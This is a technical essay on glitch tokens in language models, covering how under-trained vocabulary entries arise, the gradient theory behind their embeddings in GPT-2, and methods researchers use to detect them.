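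A rule based on appearance can also miss real glitch tokens. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) sorts glitch tokens from several models by their spelling. One type consists of common words joined together, such as "ByPrimaryKey" in GPT-4, and another consists entirely of non-letter characters. The second type was the most frequent in both GPT-4 (47.59% of glitch tokens) and GPT-3.5-Turbo (44.09%). GPT-2 has a different vocabulary, so its proportions may differ. But both types would look normal in a list about programming, beside legitimate tokens like "++" and "();". R1 could therefore accept a programming neuron with several glitch tokens in its list without detecting them.

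Three strings in the table are more suspicious than the fragments. "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint" looks like a row of website button labels with the spaces removed, "assetsadobe" could come from a web address, and `"]=>` resembles program output. The lists for neurons 985 and 2687 make sense despite one very odd string each. Only a test on GPT-2 Small could show whether the model mishandles the three strings. If it does, glitch tokens occur even in lists with a clear topic, and the lists that Gibson describes may be the extreme end of a range rather than a separate kind.

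The published lists may understate how common such strings are. R1 was prompted to include all 50 tokens, but several lists are shorter. Neuron 201 has 24 tokens, neuron 510 has 32, and R1 wrote that it received only 29 for neuron 2578. Gibson's printout may have stopped at tokens with a contribution of 5.0. That would explain why none of the short lists has fewer than 20 tokens, since every selected neuron has at least 20 above that value. Alternatively, R1 may have left tokens out when it rewrote the lists. If so, it could have removed some of the strangest ones, making the accepted neurons look cleaner than they are.

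R1's strictness may also have varied. The format of its notes changes at neuron 1590 and again at neuron 2592, which suggests that it labeled the neurons in several batches. It had no fixed cut-off to keep its decisions consistent between batches. A more reliable filter would use a list of confirmed glitch tokens for GPT-2 Small, fixed in advance, and count how many occur in the top 50 tokens of every neuron, including those that R1 accepted.

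### Glitch tokens in other lists made from weights

Gibson's sentence appears to be the only report of glitch tokens dominating the input lists of neurons. Related cases appear in output lists, such as Apollo Research's list with "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", but that list is for a feature rather than a neuron and has only one such string near the top.

A more recent method makes such lists without choosing a neuron or feature at all. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applies singular value decomposition to the table that a model uses to score output tokens. This standard technique breaks a table of numbers into a set of directions, ordered by how much of the table each one accounts for. If $W_t$ is the row of the table for token $t$, $v_k$ is the $k$-th direction and $\sigma_k$ is its strength (the singular value), then each token gets the score

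$$u_k(t) = \frac{W_t \cdot v_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

Dividing by $\sigma_k$ doesn't change the order of the tokens, so this is the same ranking as an output list, with $v_k$ in place of a neuron's output weights. The sign of $v_k$ is arbitrary, so either end of the ranking can count as the top. The method takes five lines of code and doesn't require running the model. Miyashita used it on the open-weight models GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found that many of the lists had a recognizable theme.

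According to a web summary of *Five lines of code expose what your language model really learned* (2026), the paper's method also detects glitch tokens, including one listed as "shokubutsu-hyakka-tsu". The summary doesn't give the token's rank or the model. If the claim is right, glitch tokens can stand out in a ranking that uses no neurons, attention heads or calibration text, so Gibson's approximations would not be necessary to produce the effect. The cause in GPT-2 Small could still be different, but GPT-2's input and output embeddings are tied, so any unusual direction in its output table is also in the embeddings that Gibson's input lists start from.

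## How tokens end up untrained and where their embeddings lie

Glitch tokens enter the vocabulary because the text sample used to build the tokenizer differs from the text used to train the model, and no later step removes them. Whether their embeddings are unusual depends on how they entered the vocabulary and how training then affected them.

### Two bodies of text

Land and Bartolo counted the tokens that various models fail to repeat, and the counts show how much this mismatch matters. GPT-NeoX-20B and its tokenizer were both trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and only 10 of the 993 most suspicious tokens in its vocabulary failed. OLMo reuses that tokenizer but was trained on different text, and 178 of 993 failed. GPT-2's vocabulary shows a similar pattern, with 67 of 999 failing in GPT-2 XL and 200 of 999 in GPT-J, whose training text was probably less like the tokenizer's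 sample. The models also differ in size and design, so the comparison isn't fully controlled, but the gap between 10 and 178 would be hard to explain without the mismatch.

OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text in full, so anyone who wants to know how often a token occurred in it has to search OpenWebText instead. OpenWebText comes in 20,610 files, each containing many web pages. Some of the tokens that GPT-2 handles abnormally occur in almost none of them:

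| Token | Files that contain it | Probable source |
|---|---|---|
| "assetsadobe" | 0 | Web addresses on nature.org, a conservation charity's site |
| "EStreamFrame" | 0 | A Python library for the games platform Steam |
| "catentry" | 4 | A shop's inventory data |
| "UCHIJ" | 5 | Crash logs from the game Minecraft |
| `"]=>` | 32 | Program code |

Two of these tokens, "assetsadobe" and `"]=>`, appear in Gibson's published lists for the photography neuron and the role-playing neuron. Because these tokens are rare, it is more likely that even lists with a clear topic contain some under-trained tokens.

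"BuyableInstoreAndOnline" probably comes from the website of David's Bridal, an American wedding-dress retailer. Given only this string, the larger model GPT-3 wrote metadata like that in the source code of the shop's product pages, such as product numbers and colour options. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why the tokenizer's sample contained so much of this material. The sample may have included a few websites in bulk, and byte-pair encoding turns text that repeats on thousands of product pages into long tokens.

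Several Japanese tokens prompt GPT-2 to write about Puzzle & Dragons, a mobile game, but the mismatch is less certain for these tokens. Given only "ーン", GPT-2 mostly writes about the game. In OpenWebText, the token occurs in 635 files, often as part of an English word written in Japanese script, such as "ブロックチェーン" ("blockchain"). GPT-2 could hardly have learned to associate the token with the game without training on text about it, so its actual training data may have contained more about Puzzle & Dragons than OpenWebText does.

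A token with a high raw count may also be poorly trained. When software repeatedly decodes text with the wrong character set, it produces growing runs of "ÃÂ", and GPT-2's vocabulary has entries for runs of doubling length, up to 64 characters. Byte-pair encoding creates such a series because in a long run each new token's most common neighbour is another copy of itself. The longest of these tokens occurs 9,468 times in OpenWebText, but only on a few dozen pages from archive.org. A model could be trained on the token thousands of times and learn only that more of the same follows. Even ".[", which occurs in 20,604 of the 20,610 files, mostly in Wikipedia references, appears in one informal catalogue of glitch tokens. Rarity is therefore probably not the only cause of glitch behaviour.

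### Entries left over from longer tokens

Some vocabulary entries, such as " TheNitrome", were useful only as steps towards longer ones. GPT-2 numbers its entries in the order in which the tokenizer's training created them, starting with the most common pairs. " TheNitrome" is entry 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is entry 42,090. Neighbouring merges this far down the list have almost the same counts, so the full username must have been nearly as common in the sample as the fragment, and the fragment must rarely have appeared outside it.

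A fragment can be rare on its own even when its entry number is far from those of the longer tokens that contain it. " practition" is entry 17,629, while " practitioners" is 24,068 and " practitioner" is 32,110. Suppose, with invented counts, that the stem occurred 10,000 times in the sample, 6,000 of them in the plural and 3,990 in the singular. The tokenizer's training would create the stem when the most common remaining pair had a count of 10,000, the plural when that count had fallen to 6,000, and the singular when it had fallen to 3,990. Only 10 occurrences of the stem would remain as a separate token for the model to train on.

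The actual remainder in OpenWebText is about as small, with only 13 examples of " practition" outside the two full words. Most are misspellings, words broken across lines, or rare forms such as "practitioning". One is "practitionerr", which the tokenizer splits into " practition" and "err" instead of " practitioner" and "r" because it applies merges in the order it learned them, and "err" (entry 8,056) came long before " practitioner".

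"BuyableInstoreAndOnline" left behind a series of fragments, including "InstoreAndOnline" and "oreAndOnline". A shorter fragment, "oreAnd", also appears in function names such as "IgnoreAndReturn". Not all fragments behave like glitch tokens. In informal tests on GPT-2, "ortunately" did, but " volunte" did not.

GPT-2's vocabulary includes all 256 possible bytes, but UTF-8, the standard encoding for text on the web, uses only 243 of them. The other 13 have embeddings even though they cannot appear in properly encoded text. Land and Bartolo also found that nearly all the ASCII control characters, including the tab, seem untrained in GPT-2, which suggests that OpenAI removed them from the training text.

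### The gradient for a token that never appears

In GPT-2, the embedding of a token that never appears in training still moves from its random starting values, because the embeddings are tied, meaning that the model also uses them to score possible next tokens. The model scores all 50,257 vocabulary entries at every position of every training text, and each score affects the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

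Let $h$ be the final vector at some position, after the model's last LayerNorm, and let $E_k$ be the embedding of token $k$. The score of token $k$ is $h \cdot E_k$, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$. If the correct next token is $y$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -\,h \cdot E_y + \log \sum_j e^{h \cdot E_j} .$$

To find out how training changes $E_k$, differentiate with respect to it. The first term contributes $-h$ if $k$ is the correct token and nothing otherwise. The second contributes $h$ multiplied by $e^{h \cdot E_k} / \sum_j e^{h \cdot E_j}$, which is simply $p_k$. The gradient is therefore

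$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_k} = (p_k - y_k)\,h ,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. Training moves each embedding a small step against its gradient. An unseen token $u$ is never the correct one, so its step is always

$$\Delta E_u = -\,\eta\, p_u\, h ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. Every position in the training text pushes the embedding away from the final vector at that position.

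A toy model shows why unseen tokens end up together. Suppose that it has four tokens, all with the embedding (0, 0), so that each gets a probability of 1/4. The training text has two positions, with final vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1). Token A is correct at the first and token B at the second, while C and D never appear. With a learning rate of 1, adding the steps for both positions gives these embeddings:

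| Token | Embedding after one round |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) |
| B | (1, −1) |
| C | (−1, 0) |
| D | (−1, 0) |

C and D have moved to the same point, directly opposite the average of the two final vectors, (2, 0). If they had started at different random points, the same push would have moved both and left the difference between them unchanged. The push also weakens quickly. After this round, the probability of C at either position has fallen from 25% to about 0.6%, so the next push on it is about 40 times weaker.

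In practice the movement may last longer than this suggests, because language models are usually trained with Adam. This optimizer divides the step for each parameter by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so small gradients can still cause sizeable steps.

The gradient also shows how rare a token must be to behave as if unseen. When training starts, every token has a probability of about 1/50,257, so a position where the token is correct pulls its embedding towards $h$ with a weight of 50,256/50,257, as strongly as 50,256 positions where it is wrong push it away. A few dozen appearances in billions of tokens would barely alter the total push but could still teach the model something about the token's context.

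### When the pushes agree

The pushes add up only if the final vectors have something in common. If they pointed equally in all directions, they would largely cancel. Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, worked out when this happens. They considered one token that never appears, held all the model's other numbers fixed, and asked which embedding would minimise the loss. Up to terms that don't depend on the embedding $w$, the loss over $M$ positions is

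$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log\left(e^{h_i \cdot w} + C_i\right),$$

where $C_i$ is the sum of the exponentiated scores of all the other tokens. Now suppose that some direction $v$ has a negative dot product with every final vector $h_i$. Moving $w$ along $v$ lowers the unseen token's score at every position, and moving it further lowers the scores more. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite length, and the best embedding is infinitely far away.

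Gao and colleagues proved that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the final vectors (every point that a weighted average of them can reach) doesn't include the origin. They then showed that LayerNorm almost guarantees this. GPT-2's final LayerNorm produces vectors of the form $h = g \odot z + b$, where $g$ is the gain, $b$ is the bias, $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors number by number, and the numbers in $z$ always add up to 0. Take the vector whose entries are $1/g_i$. Its dot product with any final vector is

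$$\sum_i \frac{g_i z_i + b_i}{g_i} = \sum_i z_i + \sum_i \frac{b_i}{g_i} = \sum_i \frac{b_i}{g_i} .$$

The result does not depend on the input text. Unless the result is exactly zero, either this vector or its opposite has a negative dot product with every final vector the model can produce. Moving a token's embedding along this line can therefore raise or lower the token's score by the same amount for every input. GPT-2 has no separate output bias for each token, so this constant shift is useful for recording how common each token is.

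The theorem doesn't determine how far the embedding moves, or which direction it takes when more than one is possible. Weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks weights slightly at each step, would keep the embedding from growing without limit. Land and Bartolo make a less formal version of the argument, citing Biś and colleagues (2021). They argue that untrained tokens move away from the model's mean output vector and end up sharing a direction, which the model can use to give all of them very low scores.

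Most glitch tokens are rare rather than completely absent, so the argument needs an extension. Gao and colleagues split the loss into a part from sentences without the token and a part from the share $\varepsilon$ of sentences that contain it. If $w^*$ is the best embedding for the first part alone and $w^*_\varepsilon$ is the best for the whole, then for small $\varepsilon$

$$\|w^* - w^*_\varepsilon\|^2 \le \frac{4\varepsilon B}{\alpha - \varepsilon(\alpha+\beta)} .$$

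Here $\alpha$ measures how sharply the first part of the loss curves around its minimum, while $B$ and $\beta$ limit the size and curvature of the second part. The bound is roughly ten times smaller for a token that is ten times rarer. Nearly all sentences contain neither of two rare tokens, so the two tokens' best embeddings should be close to each other.

The experiments behind this theory used models other than GPT-2. Gao and colleagues trained a Transformer to translate English into German and found that its word embeddings lay in a narrow cone, with positive cosine similarity between almost all pairs. Embeddings from Word2Vec, an older method, were spread around the origin. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) tested the role of rare tokens more directly. Freezing their embeddings during training was enough to reduce the crowding across the whole vocabulary, which suggests that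 rare tokens help cause the cone as well as end up in it.

### Tied and separate tables

In a model with separate input and output embedding tables, the gradient above applies only to an unseen token's output embedding. The input embedding affects the loss only when the token occurs in the text, so for an unseen token its gradient is exactly zero. It keeps its random starting values unless weight decay shrinks it towards zero. If weight decay removes 0.006% of every number at each step, about 55% of the embedding's original length is left after 10,000 steps and about 5% after 50,000.

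Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, tracked both embedding tables during the training of a version of OLMo-1B that keeps them separate. After 20,000 steps, the input embeddings still had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with their starting values, compared with 0.56 for the output embeddings. These averages cover the whole vocabulary, so even tokens that appeared often in training had changed less as inputs than as outputs.

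When the input and output tables are tied, the output side has the stronger influence. In the first 1,000 steps of training a tied OLMo-1B, it supplied about 70% of the gradient to the shared table. The finished tied table also resembled the untied model's output table more than its input table, with average cosine similarities of 0.72 and 0.53 after the best linear alignment. In another run, Lopardo and colleagues multiplied the input gradients by five. The table shifted towards the input side as expected, but only slightly (from 0.216 to 0.222 after 10,000 steps). Each result comes from a single training run, and they did not test GPT-2.

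When a token never appears in the training data, all of the gradient for its embedding comes from the output side. In GPT-2, its embedding therefore depends only on its random initialization, those gradient updates, and any weight decay. The first layer reads the same embedding as input, but training never adjusted that layer to it. This matters when a researcher ranks all 50,257 vocabulary entries for a neuron.

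### Measurements on GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small's embedding table has a strong common direction, as the theory suggests. In a singular value decomposition, the direction that accounts for most of the table runs almost exactly through the centroid, the average of all the embeddings. All 50,257 tokens lie on the same side of the origin along this direction. The next two directions split the vocabulary into two clusters, tokens that begin with a space and tokens that don't.

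The pushes from the output can't fully explain why the centroid is away from the origin. At any position, the probabilities and the values $y_k$ each add up to 1, so under plain gradient descent the pushes on the whole vocabulary cancel. In the toy example, the four embeddings still average (0, 0). With Adam, the pushes need not cancel because it rescales every step separately, and the input side also adds gradients. Either could have moved GPT-2's centroid away from the origin, but these measurements can't separate their effects.

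Three properties of an embedding go with the token's frequency:

- Dimension 138, one of the 768 numbers, tends to be higher for tokens that are common in OpenWebText and for those that entered the vocabulary early.
- Length tends to be smaller for common tokens.
- Position along the main direction is related to both, since dimension 138 contributes a lot to that direction and the longest and shortest embeddings tend to be at its ends.

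The three overlap only partly, and nobody has published exact correlations for them. Dimension 138 looks especially important because the LayerNorm before the MLP has an unusually high gain for it in several layers. A plausible guess is that GPT-2 stores a token's overall frequency there as a starting point for its predictions.

Tokens for the names of dragons in Puzzle & Dragons are an exception. They are rare in OpenWebText but have high values in dimension 138, as if they were common. This is consistent with GPT-2's ability to write about the game, and makes it even more doubtful that the model hardly saw these tokens in training.

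Embedding length is a less reliable guide, at least across models. Lopardo and colleagues found that after 10,000 training steps in the tied OLMo-1B, length increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and decreased only for the most common tokens, so a short embedding could belong to a very common token or a very rare one.

GPT-2 Small has a group of tokens that may have short embeddings for the second reason. On a plot of embedding length against dimension 138, many strings from web code and other machine-readable text form a tight clump. Their lengths are short and almost identical, and their values in dimension 138 are low and similar, though neither value is extreme for the vocabulary as a whole. One guess, made when the clump was first described in 2021, is that it is a "wastebasket" where training puts tokens that don't help predict the training text. GPT-3's behavior is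 some evidence against this, since it uses such tokens to write sensible web addresses and metadata, but GPT-3 is far larger and was trained on different text.

The gradient may explain why the embeddings of unseen tokens would form a clump. Random starting vectors with 768 numbers all have nearly the same length. If training adds the same vector to each, they will still have nearly the same length as one another and will have similar values in every dimension, which would look like a clump. Nobody appears to have tested this on GPT-2 Small. The tokens for the 13 bytes that UTF-8 never uses would be a good test, because they almost certainly never appeared in training and should lie in the clump if this explanation is right.

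"BuyableInstoreAndOnline" does not fit so neatly. It has one of the five lowest values in dimension 138, as a very rare token should, but its embedding is among the 20 longest in the vocabulary. It is also nearly parallel to several much shorter embeddings, many of them from the clump. This has an odd effect when one compares embeddings by dot product. A token would normally have a higher dot product with itself than with any other token, but a short vector $u$ has a higher one with a longer vector $v$ whenever

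$$|v| \cos\theta > |u| ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. If $v$ is 1.5 times as long as $u$ and their cosine similarity is 0.9, then $u \cdot v$ is 1.35 times $u \cdot u$. For several of the shorter tokens, "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" is the vector $v$.

The embeddings of glitch tokens in GPT-2 Small therefore don't all lie in one place, although some share a direction and differ mainly in length. A common push explains the shared direction much better than the different lengths, because it should have moved every unseen token by a similar amount. A token's string may have occurred a few times in the training text, which would have given its embedding extra gradients from the input side, but this is conjecture.

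## How glitch tokens are identified

Researchers have no agreed test for glitch tokens. Some count how often a token occurred in training, some examine its embedding or the activations it causes, and others prompt the model to repeat it. These methods need different kinds of access and produce different errors. They also give very different totals. For one vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, two published counts differ by a factor of 40.

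### Counting occurrences

The most direct test for under-training is to run the tokenizer over the training text and count each token. A plain text search would overcount some tokens, because a search for "practition" also finds every "practitioner", which the tokenizer encodes as a different token. The main obstacle is that few developers publish their training text.

The developers of OLMo provided token counts, which Land and Bartolo compared with the model's embeddings. The two were strongly correlated, from the rarest tokens to the most common. A low count is therefore good evidence of a poorly trained embedding, but it doesn't show that the model mishandles the token. A high count can also mislead, as it does for the long runs of "ÃÂ". Guessing without counts is risky too. Land and Bartolo expected some special-purpose markers to be untrained, but many seemed to have occurred in training,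 probably because code and guides about language models mention them as plain text.

### Distance from the centroid

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, accidentally discovered the first method for finding glitch tokens while grouping the vocabulary with k-means clustering. This procedure assigns each embedding to the nearest of several centres, then moves each centre to the average of its group. To interpret each group, the researchers looked up the token nearest its centre. They kept getting the same few strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", which rarely belonged to the group.

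Many glitch tokens are among the tokens whose embeddings are closest to the centroid of the whole vocabulary. In GPT-J, the embedding of " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from the centroid, while the average token's is about 1.003 away. An earlier guess that glitch tokens had the shortest embeddings was wrong.

A simplified calculation shows how such a token can be nearest to the centre of a group it doesn't belong to. In GPT-2 Small, an average token is 3.39 from the centroid, and the nearest tokens are 1.53 from it. Suppose a group has 100 members, each 3.39 from the centroid and all in directions at right angles to one another. Their average is only 3.39/√100, or about 0.34, from the centroid, so each member is about 3.37 from the centre of its own group. A token 1.53 from the centroid, in a direction at right angles to all of theirs, is only about 1.57 from that centre. Members of real groups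 point in more similar directions, which weakens the effect.

Glitch tokens are close to the centroid in some models but not in others. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reports that in GPT-2 XL they are among the farthest tokens from the centroid, and the nearest are ordinary tokens such as " It" and " There". The glitch token " TheNitrome" is 3.324 from the centroid in GPT-2 XL, where the average distance is 1.838, but 1.536 from it in GPT-2 Small, where the average is 3.391.

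Even in GPT-2 Small, distance does not reliably identify glitch tokens. The 20 farthest tokens include "soDeliveryDate", "inventoryQuantity", "isSpecialOrderable" and "natureconservancy", all of which Rumbelow and Watkins list as candidate glitch tokens. But "quickShip", which looks like part of the same kind of shop data, is among the nearest. The far end also contains pieces of common words, such as "theless" and "terday", so a cut-off there would include many harmless fragments.

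The tokens nearest the centroid are more uniform. The 21 nearest that Rumbelow and Watkins print are all between 1.53 and 1.54 from it. Six are bytes that UTF-8 never uses, 12 are ASCII control characters, and the other three are " externalToEVA", "quickShip" and " TheNitrome". The bytes can be identified from their entry numbers because GPT-2's vocabulary lists the 256 single bytes in a fixed order. Bytes that almost certainly never occurred in training are at practically the same distance as three glitch strings, which fits the idea that training pushed them all in the same way.

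### Asking the model to repeat a token

A repetition test examines a model's behaviour directly and requires only the ability to prompt it. Rumbelow and Watkins asked a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, which shares GPT-2's vocabulary, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. After they removed the tokens it repeated correctly, a few thousand remained. They then asked ChatGPT to copy these in lists of 50, which left 374.

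They judged about 133 of these "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". The second group consists largely of word fragments that ChatGPT completed instead of copying. It turned "bsite" into "website" and "ignty" into "sovereignty", so it had evidently learned which words the fragments belong to. For " SolidGoldMagikarp", it wrote the unrelated word "distribute". Results from a hosted model can go out of date quickly. ChatGPT stopped behaving this way within days of the first post.

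GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions and almost never repeated a glitch token when simply asked. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore gave it three examples of a string followed by its copy, then a new string to continue in the same way. They ran this on 85 glitch tokens, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings:

| Model | Glitch tokens repeated | Words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
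|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The nonsense strings are a useful control. GPT-2 Small can usually copy a string it has never seen, presumably because the tokenizer splits it into familiar pieces. Glitch tokens are hard to copy because each is a single unfamiliar unit.

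The 18 failures on ordinary words are a serious problem for testing GPT-2 Small's whole vocabulary this way. Suppose that 1% of its tokens, about 500, are glitch tokens. If 79% of them and 18% of all other tokens failed the test, there would be about 400 correct detections and 9,000 false alarms, so fewer than one failure in 20 would be a glitch token. The true false-alarm rate may differ, since many vocabulary entries are fragments rather than words, but a single prompt of this kind is clearly not enough for so small a model.

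### Combining embeddings with prompts

Land and Bartolo reduce the number of false alarms by using embeddings to choose candidates and prompts to confirm them. For a model with tied embeddings, the researcher first picks some reference tokens that are almost certainly untrained, such as the bytes that UTF-8 never uses, and averages their embeddings:

$$u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} E_r ,$$

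where $R$ is the set of reference tokens. Every token $t$ then gets a score equal to its cosine distance from this average:

$$d(t) = 1 - \frac{E_t \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{|E_t|\,|u_{\text{ref}}|} .$$

A score near 0 means that the token's embedding points in almost the same direction as those of the untrained tokens. The embedding's length does not affect the score. If $u_{\text{ref}}$ is (1, 0), a token at (3, 0) has a cosine distance of 0, although it is 2 units away. A token at (0.6, 0.8) is about 0.9 units away but has a cosine distance of 0.4.

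The score compares tokens with known untrained ones, so it doesn't matter whether these lie close to the centroid, as in GPT-2 Small, or far from it, as in GPT-2 XL. It also ignores embedding length, so it should catch "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" in GPT-2 Small even though that token's embedding is unusually long. For models with separate tables, Land and Bartolo use the length of the input embedding, which needs no reference tokens but depends on how the developers applied weight decay.

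Land and Bartolo then test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with three prompts. The first shows a long series of identical trials in which a device copies its input. The second shows an assistant explaining what strings mean, always in the same words, and the third repeats the token over and over. The model generates three tokens for each prompt, and a candidate counts as confirmed only if the model gives the correct token a probability below 1% at all nine positions.

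Testing only 2% of the vocabulary misses few glitch tokens. When Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens in OLMo, 191 met the 1% criterion, and 175 of these were among the 993 ranked most suspicious by input-embedding length. Other versions of the score found up to 179 of the 191. In GPT-2 Medium, four versions, including one that first subtracts the centroid from every embedding, each led to 49 confirmed tokens.

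The prompts can still wrongly flag a token that the model receives as input but never has to output. For example, the start-of-text marker in AI21's Jamba model has a clearly well-trained embedding, but the model gives the marker a probability of about one in 100 million when prompted to repeat it. The strict threshold also misses some tokens that pass the prompts but cause problems elsewhere. The method skips tokens that are only part of a character, because these are difficult to put into a prompt.

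For models whose weights are private, Land and Bartolo could use only the prompting step. They took likely glitch tokens from open models with the same tokenizer, presented them as passwords in a Python list, and asked the model to reformat the list without changing them. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o failed on many of these strings. Claude 2.1 failed on some of the candidates from its predecessor's tokenizer, but the Claude 3 models, which probably use a different tokenizer, failed on none of them.

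### Activations inside the model

*GlitchProber* looks for glitch tokens by their effects inside the network, which makes it the method closest to neuron analysis. The study first asked the chat version of Llama 2 7B to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens, and the model failed on 6,425. The study then compared the model's activations for these tokens with its activations for an equal number of normal tokens.

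Each hidden unit in Llama 2's MLP layers multiplies two numbers, called the gate and the data. When the study reduced these values to two dimensions and plotted them, normal tokens formed a dense cluster and glitch tokens were widely scattered. The plots include no measure of spread, and part of the scatter may come from variety within the glitch group. A fifth of the vocabulary failed the prompt, so the group probably mixes several kinds of token, including rare strings, word fragments and pieces of other scripts.

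The difference between the groups also grew with depth and was largest in layers 19 to 31, near the output, measured by how far one distribution of values would have to shift to match the other. The finding is therefore limited evidence about Gibson's neurons, which are all in the first layer of a much smaller model.

To detect glitch tokens, *GlitchProber* tests a random 10% of the vocabulary by having the model repeat each token, then trains a classifier on the activations from that sample and uses it to screen the rest. The model is then asked to repeat each flagged token, and those it repeats correctly are dropped. The reported precision of 100% is unsurprising, because this final check is the same kind of test that defines a glitch token. The recall of 64.47% is more informative, and means that the tool misses about a third of glitch tokens. It takes 89 minutes per model on average,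 compared with nearly 27 hours for testing every token.

The study also tried to repair glitch tokens by changing activations. It identified neurons that are active on over 99% of normal tokens and others that are silent on all normal tokens, then moved the glitch tokens' activations towards those patterns. This repaired an average of 50.06% of the glitch tokens across five models, which suggests that the unusual activations help cause the failures.

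### Searching by uncertainty

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, replace fixed patterns in embeddings or activations with a measure of the model's uncertainty. They ask the model to repeat a token and calculate the entropy of its prediction at the point where the token should appear:

$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid t)\,\log P(v \mid t) ,$$

where $P(v \mid t)$ is the probability of writing token $v$ when the prompt asks for $t$. If the model gives one token 99% and another 1%, the entropy is about 0.06. If it gives each 50%, the entropy is 0.69.

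To avoid running the model on the whole vocabulary, the search starts from one token $t_0$, takes its 32 nearest neighbours in embedding space, and estimates their entropies from the gradient:

$$H(t) \approx H(t_0) + \nabla H(t_0) \cdot (E_t - E_{t_0}) .$$

The search runs the model on the eight neighbours with the highest estimated entropy and continues from the one whose true entropy is highest. It stays local because the estimate is accurate only for small changes in the embedding. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model also fails to repeat it with two further prompts, taken from earlier detection methods.

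Across ten models, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens that the search selected were glitch tokens by this test, about 10% more than the best earlier method found. The search uses high entropy only to choose which tokens to test. If a glitch token makes the model confidently write the wrong token, entropy is low, so the search may reach that glitch token late or not at all. The search also needs the model's weights to calculate gradients.

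### How the definition decides the count

Most of these methods define a glitch token by repetition alone. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, use a wider definition, under which the model must repeat the token, spell it character by character and count its characters. A token that fails any of the three tasks is a glitch token. They tested every token in ten open-weight models, and also counted how many would remain under narrower definitions:

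| A token is a glitch token if the model fails at | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |
| Repetition or spelling | 16,579 (12.9%) | 23,706 (9.5%) |
| Repetition, spelling or length | 22,026 (17.17%) | 29,451 (11.86%) |

Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 glitch tokens in Llama 3 8B, which has the same vocabulary size as Llama 3.1. That is 0.4% of the vocabulary and one fortieth of the largest count in the table.

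The extra tasks account for only part of the gap, because the count for repetition alone is 21 times as high as Land and Bartolo's. The two studies tested different versions of the model, and Land and Bartolo ran their prompts on only 2% of the vocabulary. But that restriction made little difference in OLMo, so the criterion for passing probably matters more. Tang and colleagues require the model's single most likely answer to match the token exactly. If a model gives a token a probability of 40% and the same word without its leading space 50%, the token fails their test but is far above Land and Bartolo's 1% threshold. The same effect appears in Llama 2, where *GlitchProber* reports 6,425 failures and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 tokens in the base version.

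The number of glitch tokens found also depends on how capable the model is. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has the same vocabulary as the 8B model and presumably learned from much the same text, so its tokens should be about equally rare in training. But under the three-task definition it has 15,878 glitch tokens, 28% fewer than the 8B model. Land and Bartolo's count for Llama 3 falls by only 17% from the smaller model to the larger, from 556 to 462. The three-task definition, which is wider, seems to reflect more of the model's general weaknesses as well as its badly trained tokens.

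Tang and colleagues checked whether the length task affected their results. Tokens that failed only this task made up between 15% and 29% of the total, depending on the model, and leaving them out didn't change the ranking of four repair methods. That is good evidence that their comparison of repair methods is sound, but it doesn't show that these tokens have faulty embeddings. They also point out that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the length task, and infer that failures are largely specific to certain tokens. However, a model that counts badly might get short tokens right and long ones wrong, which would produce the same pattern.

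### Glitch tokens in the newest models

Tang and colleagues say that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but none of these is among the ten models they tested, and their sources for the claim are informal. For GPT-6 they cite a user's bug report of an endless repetition loop, and for Claude Opus 5 they cite a LessWrong post titled "Opus 5 glitch text". For GPT-5 they cite another LessWrong post, whose title is about what a different OpenAI model, GPT-oss, reveals about the company's training data.

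The claim is plausible, because new vocabularies are also built from text that may differ from the training text. But a repetition loop can have other causes, and strange output identifies a glitch token only if someone traces it to a particular vocabulary entry and shows that the model handles similar strings normally. Until someone does this for the three models, their glitch tokens are unconfirmed. The evidence is much stronger for the open-weight models in the study, including Qwen3.8-27B.

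### Three tokens compared

The differences between the tests are easier to see with examples. " TheNitrome" is a clear glitch token, " antagonists" is a fairly rare word, and "enegger" is the end of the well-known surname "Schwarzenegger".

| Test | " TheNitrome" | " antagonists" | "enegger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry number in GPT-2's vocabulary | 42,089 | 50,178 | 44,028 |
| Distance from the centroid in GPT-2 Small (average 3.391) | 1.536 | 3.391 | 5.412 |
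| Repetition by GPT-3 and ChatGPT | "Truly weird" | Passed | "Merely confused" |
| Land and Bartolo's test on GPT-2 | Confirmed | No published result | No published result |

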